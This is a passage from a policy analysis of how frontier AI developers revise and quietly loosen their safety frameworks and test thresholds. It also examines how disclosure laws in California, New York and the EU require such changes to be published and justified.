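Both methods assume that the suites measure the same ability. Suppose the old suite consists of short break-ins, while the new one requires a model to work through a large network for days. Two models that each solve 60% of the old suite might solve 30% and 54% of the new one, because only one of them can keep to a long plan. Their average is still 42%, but a threshold of 42% would separate two models that the old threshold treated alike. No threshold on the new suite can reproduce the old standard. The developer would have to set a new one, support it with separate evidence about the danger, and say that it had done so.

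This problem is worse for a general index. A model can score higher on Epoch's scale because it has improved at mathematics, which is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If a release threshold had depended on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's move to the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro might also have changed what the threshold measured.

### What to fix and what to replace

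Keeping the construct fixed matters most, as in Waymo's approach. The construct is the ability or protection that the test is meant to measure. The developer should also settle the scoring rule, including the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, before anyone sees the results. If the rule has to change, the developer can rescore earlier releases under the new one, provided it has kept records of their attempts.

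A set of tasks should stay the same from one suite to the next, and at least some tasks should stay hidden from the people who train the model. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden tasks, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. Outsiders could later verify that the tasks hadn't changed, without seeing them in advance.

Most of the other tasks will have to change as they leak, become too easy or turn out to be faulty. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the outset when to revise or retire a benchmark. Deciding this early would also make it harder to drop a test because of an unwelcome result. Testers also need to regularly update the attacks they use against safeguards and the tools they use to draw out a model's abilities.

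The standard can drift even when each test suite is replaced carefully. If each link between suites is off by three points at random, four links in a row will typically be off by six points. If the developer chooses the more lenient reading each time, the total error will be twelve points. Running every new suite on some of the original models limits this error, because it lets the developer link each suite directly to the first.

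## Do disclosure duties and laws prevent quiet loosening?

Outsiders can judge whether a new threshold or test is as strict as the old one only if they know that it changed. For years, developers decided for themselves how much to say about such changes. California, New York and the European Union have now adopted rules on what a developer must disclose when it revises its framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both laws put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the EU, developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to meet their obligations under the binding AI Act.

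The table is based on the text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended New York act published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the text of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The two EU deadlines come from Zhu.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
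| Changes covered | "Material" modifications | "Material" modifications | Any update |
| What the developer must do | Publish the new text within 30 days | Publish the new text within 30 days | Send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Account of the change | A justification | A justification | A changelog of "how and why", with a version number and date |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code itself |

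SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. California can fine a company that doesn't, but only the state's attorney general can sue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, such as the company ignoring its threshold. If the company instead loosens the threshold by the proper procedure, there may be no violation to report, although the law also protects these employees if they warn of a specific and substantial danger to the public.

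The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The complaint is more relevant to quiet loosening than California's lawsuit against OpenAI, whose reported allegations do not concern how the company revised its framework. In Europe, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

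The state laws leave two gaps. First, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification", and neither does New York's act, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change needs a justification. Second, the 30 days allowed for publishing a change appear to run from the date of the change. The invented developer could raise its threshold from 40 break-ins to 60 on 1 June, release a model that solves 50 of them on 8 June, and publish the new threshold on 1 July. A court might hold that the old text still bound the company on 8 June, but the law is not explicit on this. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, which might reveal the change early.

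The EU code comes closer to a notice period. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A signatory could not do this if the two-week rule also covers amendments, but the code is unclear on whether it does.

### Giving reasons and listing changes

A developer can truthfully and thoroughly explain why it changed its framework without telling readers what changed. For example, the invented developer might publish a revision with this justification: "We have updated our protections against cyberattack to reflect new evidence about how attackers use AI." Neither state law specifies what a justification must contain, so this sentence might be enough, although a list of the changes would tell readers much more.

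| Commitment | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 40 break-ins | 60 break-ins | Looser |
| Attempts at each break-in | Ten | One | Looser |
| Outside attack on the safeguards | Before release | After release | Looser |

Some developers have explained their changes more clearly than others. When Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Meta stated plainly in its changelog how its response to a High rating had changed. Meta's change was arguably more important, and a reader could understand it from one line.

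Anthropic's long account of version 3.0 shows that even a good justification can leave out changes. Zhu found that the company did not mention dropping its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. He also found that its changelog had omitted an earlier change. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind, but in October 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

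Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change to a commitment, state whether each change strengthens or weakens it, and do so in a form that readers can check against the text. He thinks the EU's changelog rule falls short because a developer can describe "how" its framework changed in general terms. A list would also help auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current text will miss any unannounced weakening and check the company against the weaker promise.

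The statistical evidence for lists is weak. Across the eight revisions with an account, developers that published more separate items left fewer changes unannounced (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But a big revision needs more items than a small one, and when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes, the correlation weakened to −0.13. The stronger argument is that a complete list would leave no change unannounced, though someone would still have to enforce completeness and decide which edits are material.

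### Before and after January 2026

Zhu found no sign that developers became more open about changes after SB 53's duty to justify them took effect on 1 January 2026. On his strict reading, the share of material changes that developers failed to announce rose from 60% before that date (92 of 153) to 67% afterwards (160 of 239). On his lenient reading, it rose from 23% to 35%.

These figures rest on eight revisions, three before that date and five after it, although Zhu's main text at one point gives three on each side. That is too few to show that the law had any effect, especially since the companies differ between the two groups. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one, and SB 53 may not cover Naver. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell.

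The comparison also leaves out xAI, which published no account of its revisions. If all of xAI's changes count as unannounced, the rates become 69% before and 72% after, so most of the apparent worsening disappears. A law that requires developers only to give reasons could also achieve that without affecting a measure of whether they list their changes.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 raises a more direct question about compliance. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no changelog, announcement or other statement to explain them. His definition of a material change applies to single commitments, while the law's undefined phrase applies to the framework as a whole, so his count does not prove a violation. But the revision replaced xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative criterion, and it would be odd if that were not material. If SB 53 covers xAI and the company published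 no justification anywhere, California would seem to have a fairly simple case.

### Redlines, replaced files and a second framework

Anthropic already discloses more than the law requires for some revisions. It has published redlines for five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Zhu lists, but not for version 3.0, which changed the policy the most. A redline takes little effort to produce and is hard to distort, since it shows every edit whether or not the company considers it important.

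Readers still have to interpret a redline. The one for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, and six contain only editorial edits, such as a new date. The other nine produce five material changes, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of them anywhere. Zhu says that a redline would satisfy his proposed duty, but by his own evidence it would not always show a change's direction. He also warns that a developer could mark every edit and leave readers to find the few that matter. Requiring both a redline and a short list of material changes would address both problems, because readers could check the list against the redline.

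A redline compares two labelled versions, so it misses changes that a developer makes without a new label. Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced under the same version label or at the same web address. Eight of the replacements were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. In the ninth, from March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework to cover only models that exceed the most capable existing ones, not those that match them, and changed the trigger for withholding a model. Both files were called version 1.1, so two people could have read different promises under the same name. The EU code requires a version number and date for every update, which should prevent this among its signatories.

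Anthropic issued the first version of a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In wording close to the law's, the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The changelog lists four versions up to July 2026. According to the March entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It revised the threshold for automated AI research in June and again in July.

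None of the entries shows whether those thresholds rose or fell. Readers could normally find out by comparing the texts, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them. The changelog may satisfy a duty to justify changes, but people outside the company can check it only if they kept copies of those versions. Having two documents also complicates enforcement. If the compliance framework is the one that counts under SB 53, Anthropic's promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be legally binding unless the framework includes them too. OpenAI also has a separate document on its legal duties.

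Outsiders can keep their own copies of developers' published policies. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits. Zhu recorded a digital fingerprint of each file he collected, so anyone can tell whether a developer has since altered it. He had to take 14 files from the Internet Archive, which stores old web pages, and could not recover three known versions. This monitoring covers only published text, so it would not detect a change to a testing procedure that the framework never described. SB 53 would not require a developer to justify such a change.

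Monitoring is harder still in Europe, because signatories to the code need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when this is needed to reduce risk. But the AI Office receives each update with its changelog, so it could compare every signatory's versions and publish how much each company had left out.

### Loosening in public

Even perfect disclosure would not stop a developer from lowering its standards. SB 53 penalises a company for breaching its threshold, but the company may rewrite an inconvenient threshold if it publishes the new text with a reason. The fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer.

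Holding developers liable for their own promises could lead them to make vaguer ones. If the invented developer promises to add safeguards to any model that solves more than 40 break-ins, a court can tell whether it kept the promise. The developer faces much less legal risk if it promises to add them when a model has "significant" ability. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex followed this pattern, since OpenAI defended itself with one reading of its own "ambiguous" wording.

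California's legislators made it easier for developers to write vague frameworks. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, safeguards and other subjects. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, so a vague framework might be easier to challenge there.

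So far there is little evidence that liability has made developers' policies vaguer. xAI dropped its numerical limit six months after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with this. But Anthropic removed its sixfold buffer in 2024 and Google DeepMind removed its example of a doubling in September 2025, both before the law applied, so they evidently had other reasons to prefer words to numbers.

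Disclosure may still discourage loosening, because journalists, customers and employees notice when a company retreats from a commitment, and some of them hold it against the company. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, people who had relied on that promise criticized the change. Karnofsky's account suggests that staff were also more reluctant to make a change because they would have to explain it.

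The damage to reputation is real, but it did not stop Anthropic from making the change, and the company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index stayed the same afterwards. The damage also depends on people noticing, and developers announce weakenings less fully than strengthenings, so they probably avoid some criticism. A duty to list changes would help most here, because it would expose each weakened commitment to criticism, including those that people now miss because the announcement is general. But the duty could also discourage honest corrections or lead companies to promise less.

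### Thresholds that a government sets

A developer cannot change a threshold that is written into law. For example, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The developer could not have redefined the harm, but it would still have judged whether its own model posed such a risk, so its judgement could have become more lenient without any change to the law.

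New York's amended RAISE Act has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

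California's AI bills also became less demanding. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 further to answer its opponents. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

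Governments can therefore soften a standard under pressure, much as companies do. Fixed legal thresholds can also go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider updating it. Raising the threshold would soften the standard, but it may well also correct a figure that had gone out of date.

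Legislators must change a law in public. New York's amending bill marks its edits to existing law, with new words underlined and deleted words in brackets. The state does not require developers to mark edits to their frameworks this way, but it could without another legislative vote. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can add publication requirements by regulation, and these could include a marked-up copy of every revised framework.
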